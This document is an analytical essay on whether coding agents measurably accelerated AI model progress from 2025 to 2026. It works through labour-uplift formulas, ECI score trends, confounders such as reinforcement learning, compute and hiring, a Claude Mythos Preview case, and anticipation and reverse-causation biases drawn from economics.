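uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and half the time spent on coding, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be √(8 × 1.3), or 3.22.

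The simple model assumes that researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding. In reality, they might code less because agents finish the code quickly, or more because coding has become so productive. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general model. It has a parameter σ for how easily more code can make up for less of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. For each σ, Kwa works out what must have happened for code output to rise 8 times:

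| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimate barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could explain so much code. If it is a good substitute, they would have moved towards coding, so a modest speed-up would be enough. Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, since it depends on M being close to e², or about 7.4.

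The result is much more sensitive to β, whose value Kwa chose because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. The simple formula gives 8^0.3, or 1.9, if researchers spent 30 percent of their time on coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent.

The uplift also depends on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. Kwa calculates that if AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In the 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would make Anthropic's real increase in code 4.4 times and lower Kwa's range for the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code that contributes little to research, because code now takes less effort to write or because working with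 agents is fun.

Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says colleagues at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, thinks the estimate puts too much weight on a single metric.

The estimate applies to the second quarter of 2026, not to when Anthropic adopted agents. Kwa puts the code multiple for the last quarter of 2025 at only 2.5. The simple formula converts that to an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6, and the same correction for longer code reduces it to √(2.5/1.83), or about 1.17. The uplift should have been smaller still in spring 2025, so 1.3 looks high for that period.

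### The break to expect from spring 2025

Getting from labour uplift to model progress takes two more steps. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. Algorithms are in turn only part of total progress, since developers also train on more computing power. In the simplest version,

algorithmic speed-up = (labour uplift)^a × (change in experiment compute)^(1 − a)

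total speed-up = s × (algorithmic speed-up) + (1 − s)

Here a is the weight of labour in research, and s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Progress means growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The calculation assumes that a given percentage gain in effective compute always adds the same number of ECI points.

An uplift of 1.3 in labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √1.3, or about 1.14, if labour and experiment compute are equally important and experiment compute does not change. If algorithms supply half of total progress, total progress speeds up by a factor of 0.5 × 1.14 + 0.5 = 1.07. On a trend of 15 ECI points a year, that adds about one point a year.

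A model released a year after the break would score one point above the old trend, which is far too little to see in individual models' scores. Epoch's 90 percent intervals for the leading models of spring 2026 extend about three points in either direction.

Data from more models would make the estimate more precise, but slowly. The calculation here assumes that new models keep setting records at the rate of 13 every 21 months, as they did from September 2024 to June 2026, and that the errors in the scores are independent, with the size implied by a six-point interval. With T years of evenly spaced data on each side of a known break date, the standard error of the change in slope is roughly 3.3/T^1.5 points a year. After one year on each side, the standard error would be more than three times the expected effect. The effect would reach twice its standard error only with 3.4 years of data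 on each side.

The table below repeats the calculation for larger uplifts. The last column uses Greenblatt's preferred values, which give labour a weight of 0.55 and attribute two-thirds of total progress to algorithms.

| Labour uplift | Total speed-up, equal weights | Extra ECI points a year | Years of data needed on each side | Total speed-up, Greenblatt's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.10 |
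| 1.6 | 1.13 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1.29 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 15.0 | 0.6 | 2.57 |

These waiting times are optimistic because real models also differ from the trend for reasons other than measurement error, the date of the break is uncertain, and a single developer sets fewer records than the whole industry. Agents would also improve a lot during the three years it takes to collect the data, so the dose would change during the study.

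If the 2025 trial's result, a labour "uplift" of 0.84, applied to AI researchers, agents would have slowed total progress by about 4 percent, or 0.6 points a year. The public scores can't distinguish this slowdown from a gain of one point. The steady ECI trend between 2025 and mid-2026 is therefore compatible with agents having helped a little, made no difference or slightly slowed research at first.

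### Working back from a doubling

The same formula gives the uplift needed for a large acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates it for a doubling of total progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Setting the total speed-up to 2 in the second equation gives an algorithmic speed-up of 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9.

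Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise warn against confusing a speed-up of progress with a labour uplift of the same size. Based on METR's assessment, they estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. With equal weights, that would require a labour uplift of about 5.8, while making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up total progress by a factor of only 1.15.

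An analyst can therefore reject a break for being too large. Nothing in the trial or the surveys suggests an uplift near 4 in spring 2025, so if the pace of progress had doubled soon afterwards, agents could have caused only a small part of the increase. The 2024 break fails on size as well as timing. Its slope ratio of 1.85 would have required an uplift of about 7 with equal weights, or 4.5 with Greenblatt's, when researchers had only autocomplete and chat assistants. Todd makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, a threefold speedup. An uplift of 1.6 from earlier models would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times.

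By autumn 2026 an uplift of 4 to 9 was less far-fetched. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12. If the true uplift is even half that, agents could account for a doubling. But staff estimates have been too high before, and an uplift inferred from a doubling isn't separate evidence that agents caused the doubling.

### How far to trust the formula

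The uplift needed for a large acceleration depends heavily on the formula's weights, which are judgements. Greenblatt considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, doubling the rate of progress requires an uplift of 3.7 with a labour weight of 0.7, 5.3 with a weight of 0.55, and 21 with a weight of 0.3. He reports that a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project implies about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. If its reported uplift of 4 meant serial uplift, the required uplift would be about 40, which Greenblatt finds very hard to believe.

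Estimates can also look further apart than they are because they refer to different kinds of progress. Kwa uses Greenblatt's labour weight and finds that doubling algorithmic progress alone requires an uplift of 3.5. Greenblatt's uplift of 5.3 is for doubling total progress, which includes gains from larger training runs.

The shape of the formula is uncertain too. It assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit. If the two are harder to substitute (σ = 0.5 in the more general model, with equal weights), an uplift of 1.3 would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.13, almost the same as before. An uplift of 9 would speed it up by a factor of only 1.8 instead of 3, and no uplift could more than double it. Both versions therefore give a small effect for 2025, but Cotra's range depends on compute not being a hard limit. Greenblatt thinks the simple form is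 about right for changes of less than 30-fold.

The formula describes the speed-up at one moment, but improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra argues that developers previously offset this by steadily adding people and compute, and that faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster. An uplift that rises once and then stays constant would therefore produce a burst of extra progress, after which the slope would drift back towards its old value. The uplift has to keep growing to hold the slope at twice its old value. Cotra guesses that it would need to be about 10 after several months of faster progress.

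If agents had helped by a fixed amount, a permanent change of slope would be the wrong pattern for an event study to look for. A lasting break in slope requires agents that keep improving or are used more and more, which is roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026. A study that fits one permanent break to the whole period would average over several different effects.

Experiment compute is also unlikely to stay fixed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a developer with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If experiment compute rose in proportion to an uplift of 1.3, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.14, and the expected break would double to a little over two ECI points a year. Part of that gain would come from the extra compute, even if the developer bought it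 because of agents. Tadepalli calculates that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's 2026 acceleration to less than half.

Forecasts built on formulas like these have recently been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 percent chance of an AI speedup of 1.7 times or more in November. METR's assessment implied a speedup of about 1.7 times. Labour uplift may have grown faster than the forecasters assumed, or research may depend less on compute than their formulas allow. METR may also have attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

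## Other changes that arrived at the same time

The fourth premise, that nothing else changed at about the same time, is the hardest to satisfy for coding agents. Between 2024 and 2026, developers adopted a new way of training models, used far more computing power on each answer, raised record sums, rented many more chips and hired thousands of people. Any of these could have made models improve faster.

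### What changed, and when

The table below lists the main candidates. The figures for computing power come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and *Data Insights*. Training details come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* and Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Figures from Anthropic's stock-market filing come from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The rest come from the research firms Sacra and Contrary Research, Quartz (2026), The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

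| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first reasoning model | Epoch AI |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's staff reaches about 950, up from 300 less than a year earlier | Contrary Research |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's computing capacity reaches 0.6 gigawatts, up from 0.2 a year earlier | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, trained with ten times o1's reinforcement-learning compute | Epoch AI |
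| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 uses about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining | Ord |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Sacra |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's capacity reaches 1.9 gigawatts | Epoch AI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | Sacra |
| March 2026 | OpenAI plans to nearly double its staff to 8,000 within the year | Semafor |
| April 2026 | Anthropic contracts for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2027 | Quartz |
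| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion | The Next Web |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Anthropic has 5,300 employees | Nolan |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's filing lists $630 billion of infrastructure contracts | Tully |

### Which of these could cause a break

Growing inputs don't by themselves produce a break in the trend. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If compute quadruples every year, it adds about the same number of points every year, and the slope before the event already includes them. The slope gets steeper only if compute starts to grow faster.

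By this standard, OpenAI's compute is a weak candidate for explaining a break in 2025, because it grew roughly fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. It equaled about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The surge is a better candidate for explaining the 2024 break, because chips sold in 2023 could have been used to train the models that came out a year later.

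Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, or about 41 percent a quarter, but growth seems to have sped up recently. Spending rose by about three-quarters between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion. Higher prices may account for some of the increase. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the price of compute had risen 30 percent in four months, after years of falling by about 30 percent a year.

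New chips can speed up progress in two ways. Researchers can run more experiments as soon as the chips are running, though the results take as long to reach a released model as any other research gain, perhaps four to twelve months. The developer can also train a larger model, which can be released once training and testing are finished. A single unusually large training run causes a jump in capability, while faster growth in compute makes the trend steeper for as long as it lasts.

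Funding has an effect only through what a developer buys with it, so the date of a funding round is a poor event date. Anthropic's April 2026 contract, for example, provides no computing capacity until 2027. Renting chips in existing data centres is quicker, but money raised in February 2026 still came too late to pay for training a model that Anthropic announced in early April.

Hiring should change the slope gradually, since new researchers need time to learn the work and their ideas then go through the usual delay. But Anthropic's hiring did not speed up when its engineers adopted agents. Its staff grew from 85 to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, and roughly tripled by November 2024. From then until September 2026 it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff probably grew more slowly than the total, because a rising share of the jobs were in sales. Epoch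 AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's.

The remaining explanation, a change in training method, fits the 2024 break best. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gain to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. The method is applied during post-training, so its gains could appear within months.

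Ord argues that most of the initial gain came from letting reasoning models think for longer. In one example, their chains of thought were about 30 times longer. Users benefit from longer thinking on the day of release, with no research delay. It causes a jump each time a developer allows more thinking, and a steeper slope only if the allowance keeps growing. Epoch AI notes that developers also began to use reinforcement learning more heavily in the same few months.

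### Reinforcement learning from a low base

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first, developers applied it to reasoning on a very small scale. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage of training was enough for "huge gains". He called this a "crossover point", when a new method can improve quickly because it is early on its scaling curve.

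A training method that starts as a small share of the total cost can grow quickly without adding much to it, until its share becomes large. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total cost of training if pretraining stays the same size.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
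| From 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected such growth to continue for perhaps a year and then slow to the pace of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, reinforcement learning would then contribute a fifth as much to the slope as it did at first.

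Ord adds that the gains took a lot of compute. On a mathematics contest benchmark, giving models 100 times more compute for reasoning typically raised scores from 20 to 80 percent, while the same improvement took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased this training about a million times while at most doubling total training costs, and that another million-fold increase was out of reach. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might manage one more tenfold increase at low cost. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also describes the gains with S-shaped curves, which level off.

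If this is right, progress should have sped up in 2024 and slowed to close to its old rate in about 2026, leaving models permanently ahead of the old trend. So far the ECI trend shows no such slowdown.

One reply to the argument, which Epoch AI itself raises, is that most of the progress in reasoning models may have come from better data and algorithms, which could keep improving after growth in compute slows. Longer thinking also can't replace a better model on hard tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-4o stopped improving at tasks of about ten minutes no matter how much text it could produce, while GPT-5 got past two hours. Ord's exchange rates also come mostly from OpenAI's charts for one kind of test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 chart.

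Alternatively, growth in reinforcement learning may have slowed as predicted while something else made up for it, which would be a bigger problem for an event study. Epoch's trend lines rise by about 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. If growth in reinforcement learning accounted for the whole difference and then fell by four-fifths, the frontier should have slowed to about 8 points a year. It kept rising by almost 15, which would leave about 7 points a year due to other causes, possibly including coding agents. This calculation probably exaggerates the gap, since reinforcement learning is unlikely to account for the entire difference, but it shows how a steady trend could hide a large effect of agents.

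### Why the scores can't divide the credit

With two possible causes, the basic equation needs a term for each:

y(t) = a + b·t + c1·max(0, t − t1) + c2·max(0, t − t2) + error

Suppose reinforcement learning takes effect at t1 and agents take effect four months later, at t2. Reinforcement learning might add 8 points a year and agents nothing, or each might add 4 points a year. The slope after t2 is the same in both cases. The only lasting difference is that the series is 1.3 points higher in the first case, because it gained 8 extra points a year instead of 4 during the four months between t1 and t2.

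A difference of 1.3 points is small compared with the uncertainty in a recent model's score, about 3 points either way. Averaging over many models might still reveal it. But reasoning models also brought a jump of almost 5 points, so the analyst has to allow for a jump of unknown size at t1. If that jump is 1.3 points larger, the two versions are identical from t2 onwards.

The analyst can then use only the models released in the four months between the two dates to distinguish the causes. At the rate of 13 records in 21 months, that is two or three models. Data from later years won't help, because the later scores are the same whichever cause was responsible.

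In practice, coding-agent adoption and reasoning-model releases came only one or two months apart. Half of Anthropic's engineers started using Claude Code in November 2024, two months after o1-preview and one month before the full o1. The tool's first public release came two months before o3. Gradual adoption and uncertain delays would make their effects even harder to separate.

### Adjusting for compute and staff

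An obvious remedy is to measure the other inputs and take out their effect. In the version of the equation that uses a dose, this means adding the growth rates of compute, G, and of research staff, H:

rate(t) = b + k·D(t − L) + m·G(t) + n·H(t)

Here m and n are the effects of faster growth in compute and staff. The coefficient k now measures how much faster progress is at full use of agents, given the same growth in compute and staff.

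The public data are too poor to show how much research compute and research staff grew. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 0.8 to 1.7 million. Total capacity is also a poor measure of research compute, because much of it serves customers. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between customers and research in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. If the research share fell from two-thirds to a half, a fourfold increase in capacity would only triple research compute. Neither company regularly publishes a count of its researchers.

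Even perfect figures would leave a deeper problem, because agents help pay for compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute produces better AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Coding agents may have driven this surge by becoming good enough in late 2025 (You and Bye, 2026). When Anthropic signed its April 2026 contract, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company was making its largest compute commitment yet "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth".

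Holding compute fixed removes this part of the agents' effect. In the labour and compute formula given earlier, with equal weights and unchanged experiment compute, a labour uplift of 1.6 speeds up total progress by 13 percent. If the company also has twice the experiment compute it would have had without agents, algorithms improve √(1.6 × 2) = 1.79 times as fast, and total progress speeds up by 39 percent.

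Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. The 13 percent is the gain with inputs held fixed, which is relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. The total effect, 39 percent, matters for predicting how soon better models will arrive. A study that adjusts for compute and finds that agents hardly mattered has estimated only the gain with inputs held fixed.

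Leaving compute out of the equation doesn't give the total effect either, since developers would have bought more chips anyway. The analyst would need to know how much they would have bought without agents, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that the answer changed over time. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Investors were therefore paying for most of the compute in early 2025, whereas by mid-2026 revenue was about twice the cost of compute. Revenue from agents can't explain much of the early spending, although hopes for future revenue may have attracted the investors.

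Using agents is also different from selling them. Anthropic's customers would have brought in revenue even if its own engineers had kept writing code by hand. A study of internal adoption should count only the extra revenue that came from staff using agents, for example because they improved the product faster. That amount is probably more than zero, since Claude Code's makers used it to write most of its own code, but nobody has estimated it.

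The effect through compute should be smaller for the industry as a whole than for a single company. Chip production takes years to expand, so part of what one developer gains in the short run is lost by others. Compute also directly affects the dose of agent use, because agents run on the same scarce chips as experiments. Epoch AI finds that agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A developer short of chips may have to ration agent use.

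### A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

Even a single large gain, such as Claude Mythos Preview's, is hard to attribute. Anthropic calculated that the slope of its internal index had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of the three previous models starts the new segment of the trend line. Todd offers four explanations: chance, an unusually large amount of training compute, a general skill at agentic tasks, and more productive researchers.

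If chance explains the score, either it was a lucky draw or Anthropic had been behind and caught up. The score is uncertain because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, though the company found the ratio fairly stable when it repeated the calculation without various groups of benchmarks and models. Outsiders estimated that the model was on trend on the public index, but a reader of Todd's essay pointed out that these estimates only convert Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so they are not an independent check. The same result can be ahead of Anthropic's past models and level with the whole industry's trend, as it would be if Anthropic had caught up.

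Mythos Preview may also have come from a larger training run. Its price was about five times that of the previous model, and Todd took this to suggest that it was about five times larger. Price is weak evidence of size, since a company can charge more when chips are scarce, and Fable 5, from the same class, later cost only twice as much as Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cites Greenblatt's guess that the training run used about 10^27 operations, which is roughly on the industry's existing trend. The run could still have been a large step for Anthropic.

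A training run only about three times the size of the last one could produce six months of progress in two, without any faster research. Suppose, as before, that compute and algorithms each supply half of normal progress, and that training compute normally quadruples every year. In two months, algorithms would supply one month's worth of total progress. Compute would have to supply the other five, equal to ten months of its normal growth, or a factor of about 3.2. The next models should then improve at the old rate, from a higher starting point.

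Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, is consistent with the explanation that a large training run put Mythos Preview above trend. In a discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, readers noted that Opus 4.7 continued the old trend, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. But the same pattern could appear if Mythos Preview's result were due to chance.

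Todd's third explanation is that models may be learning a general ability to plan and correct their own mistakes. A model that can do this on a task lasting several weeks might soon manage one lasting several months, so scores on long tasks would accelerate even if research did not speed up. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more agentic and coding tasks than the public one, which would make such a gain stand out. If this explanation is right, we should see continued acceleration on agentic tests and little change on others. A researcher running an event study on an index with many agentic tests could easily mistake this for faster research.

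The fourth explanation, more productive researchers, is the only one in which agents sped up the work. Todd doubts it because plausible productivity gains are too small to have caused the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It added that early claims of major contributions by Mythos Preview proved overstated on closer inspection.

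The interviews are more direct evidence than a trend line, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic keeps the details secret. The company was also judging its own model against a threshold in its safety policy, so it wasn't neutral. And interviews about a few major advances could miss many small savings, such as bugs fixed in an hour instead of a day. If Anthropic is right, though, the cause was that people found a better method, as they had with reasoning models in 2024. Todd's list doesn't include that cause.

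The explanations can also be true together. Claude Code helped Anthropic's revenue reach an annual rate of $4 billion by July 2025, and investors put $13 billion into the company that September. If that money paid for a larger training run, coding agents contributed to Mythos Preview even if they saved its researchers no time.

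## Anticipation and reverse causation

The fifth premise rules out anticipation, in which people change their behaviour early because they expect the event. AI developers are unusually likely to do this because they build the coding agents they adopt and know roughly what is coming. They also tend to adopt an agent because their newest model has made it good. Progress can then cause adoption, whereas the event study is meant to estimate the effect of adoption on progress.

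### How anticipation distorts the estimate

Suppose, ignoring the lead time, that a developer's models gain 15 points a year without agents and 20 with them. The true slope ratio is then 1.33. The table shows what an analyst would measure if staff changed their behaviour in the year before agents arrived.

| Behaviour in the year before | Points gained, year before | Points gained, year after | Measured ratio |
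|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Staff put off work worth 2 points | 13 | 22 | 1.69 |
| Staff make preparations worth 2 points | 17 | 20 | 1.18 |
| Staff put off work worth 2 points, but agents turn out useless | 13 | 17 | 1.31 |

Postponed work counts twice because it is missing from the earlier year and added to the later one. In the last row, it produces almost all of the expected break, even though agents contribute nothing.

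The third row applies if preparations help researchers before agents arrive. But if tidying code for agents takes researchers away from their experiments and helps only once agents arrive, it lowers the earlier rate, just as postponing work does.

A backlog eventually runs out, so longer windows reduce its effect on the ratio. If the windows cover two years on each side and only the last year before the event is affected, the rates in the second row become 14 and 21, and the ratio falls from 1.69 to 1.5. However, longer windows also include more unrelated changes.

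### The dip before job training

The classic example of an outcome changing before an event comes from job training. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that trainees' average earnings fell shortly before they joined a programme, and researchers have since found this "Ashenfelter's dip" in many other programmes. If someone who normally earns $1,500 a month drops to $1,000, joins a course and returns to $1,500, a before-and-after comparison gives an estimated effect of $500, even though the person might have recovered without the course.

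*Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* (Smith, 1996) describes work with James Heckman on applicants to a large American training programme, some of whom were randomly assigned to a control group that did not get the training. Within six months, the control group's average earnings returned to their level before the dip, so before-and-after comparisons overstated the benefit of training. Comparisons with people who had never applied also tended to overstate it.

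The dip in earnings before training, however, mostly reflects reverse causation rather than anticipation. Heckman and Smith (1999) found in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* that changes in employment status drove people to enrol, and that training often served as a form of job search. People enrolled because they had recently lost work, so the fall in earnings helped to cause the training. If a developer pushed its staff to use agents after a disappointing model, the same pattern would appear, and the developer's recovery would look like an effect of the agents.

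### A rise before the law changed

Early movement can also go in the same direction as the later effect. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied American states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a wrongdoer. The caps reduced doctors' legal risk. The number of doctors rose after states adopted them, but the increase had begun well before adoption.

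Economists usually take such a rise as a sign that something else was driving both the law and the outcome. Malani and Reif point out that doctors may have expected the caps, since newspapers had discussed them for years. When they leave anticipation out of the model, they estimate that the caps increased the number of doctors by 1.1 percent. When they treat the early rise as anticipation, they estimate an increase of 1.5 to 2.6 percent, plus 0.9 to 1.9 percent in each of the two years before the law. They stress that the pattern doesn't prove anticipation, and they offer no test that clearly separates the two explanations.

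Anticipation is plausible when people look ahead, have information about the coming change and gain by acting early. AI developers meet the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because agents improve so quickly that preparing for this year's version may be wasted effort.

A common remedy for a dip is to skip it and compare the later outcome with the period before the dip began. This works if the dip is a temporary setback, but not if people caused it by anticipating the event. Malani and Reif cite landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could restrict building there. Those deaths were an effect of the law, and an analyst who skipped the period would miss them. Similarly, if researchers put off work for months to wait for agents, the delay would be a real loss.

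### What AI developers may have done early

Four kinds of early response are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The idea that developers postpone projects until an agent can do them is conjecture. The closest evidence is the long-deferred clean-up work that Anthropic reports giving to Claude. In April 2026, this included more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. It seems more likely that nobody would ever have done this work than that someone was saving it for an agent.

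In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth in staff because it expected to do more with fewer people, IT Brief UK reported. Futurism linked the decision to the company's heavy losses. But in March Semafor reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff within the year, so it is unclear whether any slowdown happened.

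If a developer hires fewer researchers because it expects good agents, the event study will understate how much agents help each person. With a labour uplift of 1.6 and 20 percent fewer researchers than it would otherwise have had, a developer has only 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as much effective labour. The 1.28 figure is still the right one for predicting how fast its models will improve.

Developers buy compute in advance, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for capacity starting in 2027. They may do so to run agents for their own researchers, but this is conjecture, since Anthropic's stated reason was the growth of its business. If chips arrive before staff are ready to run many agents, developers could use them for experiments in the meantime, which would steepen the trend before adoption.

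The idea that developers rearranged their code for agents before adopting them is also conjecture. Agents probably did much of this work after adoption.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR's second developer trial provides better evidence of how people rearrange their work around AI tools. From August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 experienced open-source programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. As in the first trial, METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

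Programmers in METR's experiment increasingly avoided working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some people declined to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to this.

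When programmers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial misses the largest gains. Suppose AI cuts the time by 60 percent on one in five equally long tasks and by 10 percent on the rest. The average saving is 20 percent, but the trial finds only 10 percent if programmers hold back all the tasks in the first group. METR therefore calls the trial very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown.

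The programmers already had AI tools, so they were not anticipating their arrival. But someone who won't spend 20 hours on a job that AI could do in 2 would presumably also put it off for a month if they expected an agent by then. Concluding that research teams postpone whole projects requires a further assumption, which is more doubtful when they are racing competitors.

Some programmers in the trial also told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks that suited agents. A developer's tasks, as well as their speed, may therefore differ before and after adoption, and this difficulty continues after the waiting period ends.

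### When progress causes adoption

Better models may have brought a sudden rise in agent use at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that agentic tools went from writing 20 percent of code to 80 percent during December 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). These are round numbers from an executive whose company sells such a tool, and it is unclear whose code they cover. But the timing makes sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models that month or in the weeks before.

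Reverse causation alone doesn't create a break in the trend. If models improve by a steady 15 points a year and staff adopt agents once the agents are good enough, progress is 15 points a year before and after adoption, and the analyst correctly finds no effect. The estimate is biased when something else speeds up progress, because faster progress also brings adoption forward.

Suppose models gain 10 points a year until they reach a score of 140, when a new training method raises the rate to 20. Staff adopt agents three months later, when the score reaches 145, and the agents have no effect on research. The models gain 12.5 points in the year before adoption and 20 in the year after. The measured ratio is 1.6, but the training method caused the entire increase.

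Allowing for a lead time reduces this error. If the analyst expects the effect six months after adoption and compares the year before that date with the year after, the gains are 17.5 and 20 points and the ratio is 1.14. This works only because the training method caused a single change. If other improvements keep arriving, each one can increase adoption and be mistaken for a result of that adoption.

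Reinforcement learning may have played this role. It helped speed up progress from 2024 and probably also made models reliable enough to work as agents. If so, agents and reasoning models arrived together because they shared a cause, and developers that adopted agents later would show the same overlap.

Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on average, but one scores 3 points above the trend by luck, and that result leads everyone at the developer to adopt agents. If the next year's model is back on the trend, the gain is 18 points in the year before adoption and 12 in the year after. A developer may therefore adopt agents at a high point, unlike trainees, who join a programme at a low point and then recover.

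Adoption depends on more than model quality. OpenAI found that its legal, finance and recruiting departments took up Codex later than its engineers did. Both groups presumably had access to the same models, so the difference must come partly from their work, habits or managers.

### One model generation in order

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model built for agentic coding, shows how causation can run in both directions at once. heise online's *GPT-5.3-Codex* gives the dates for its predecessor, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives most of the other details.

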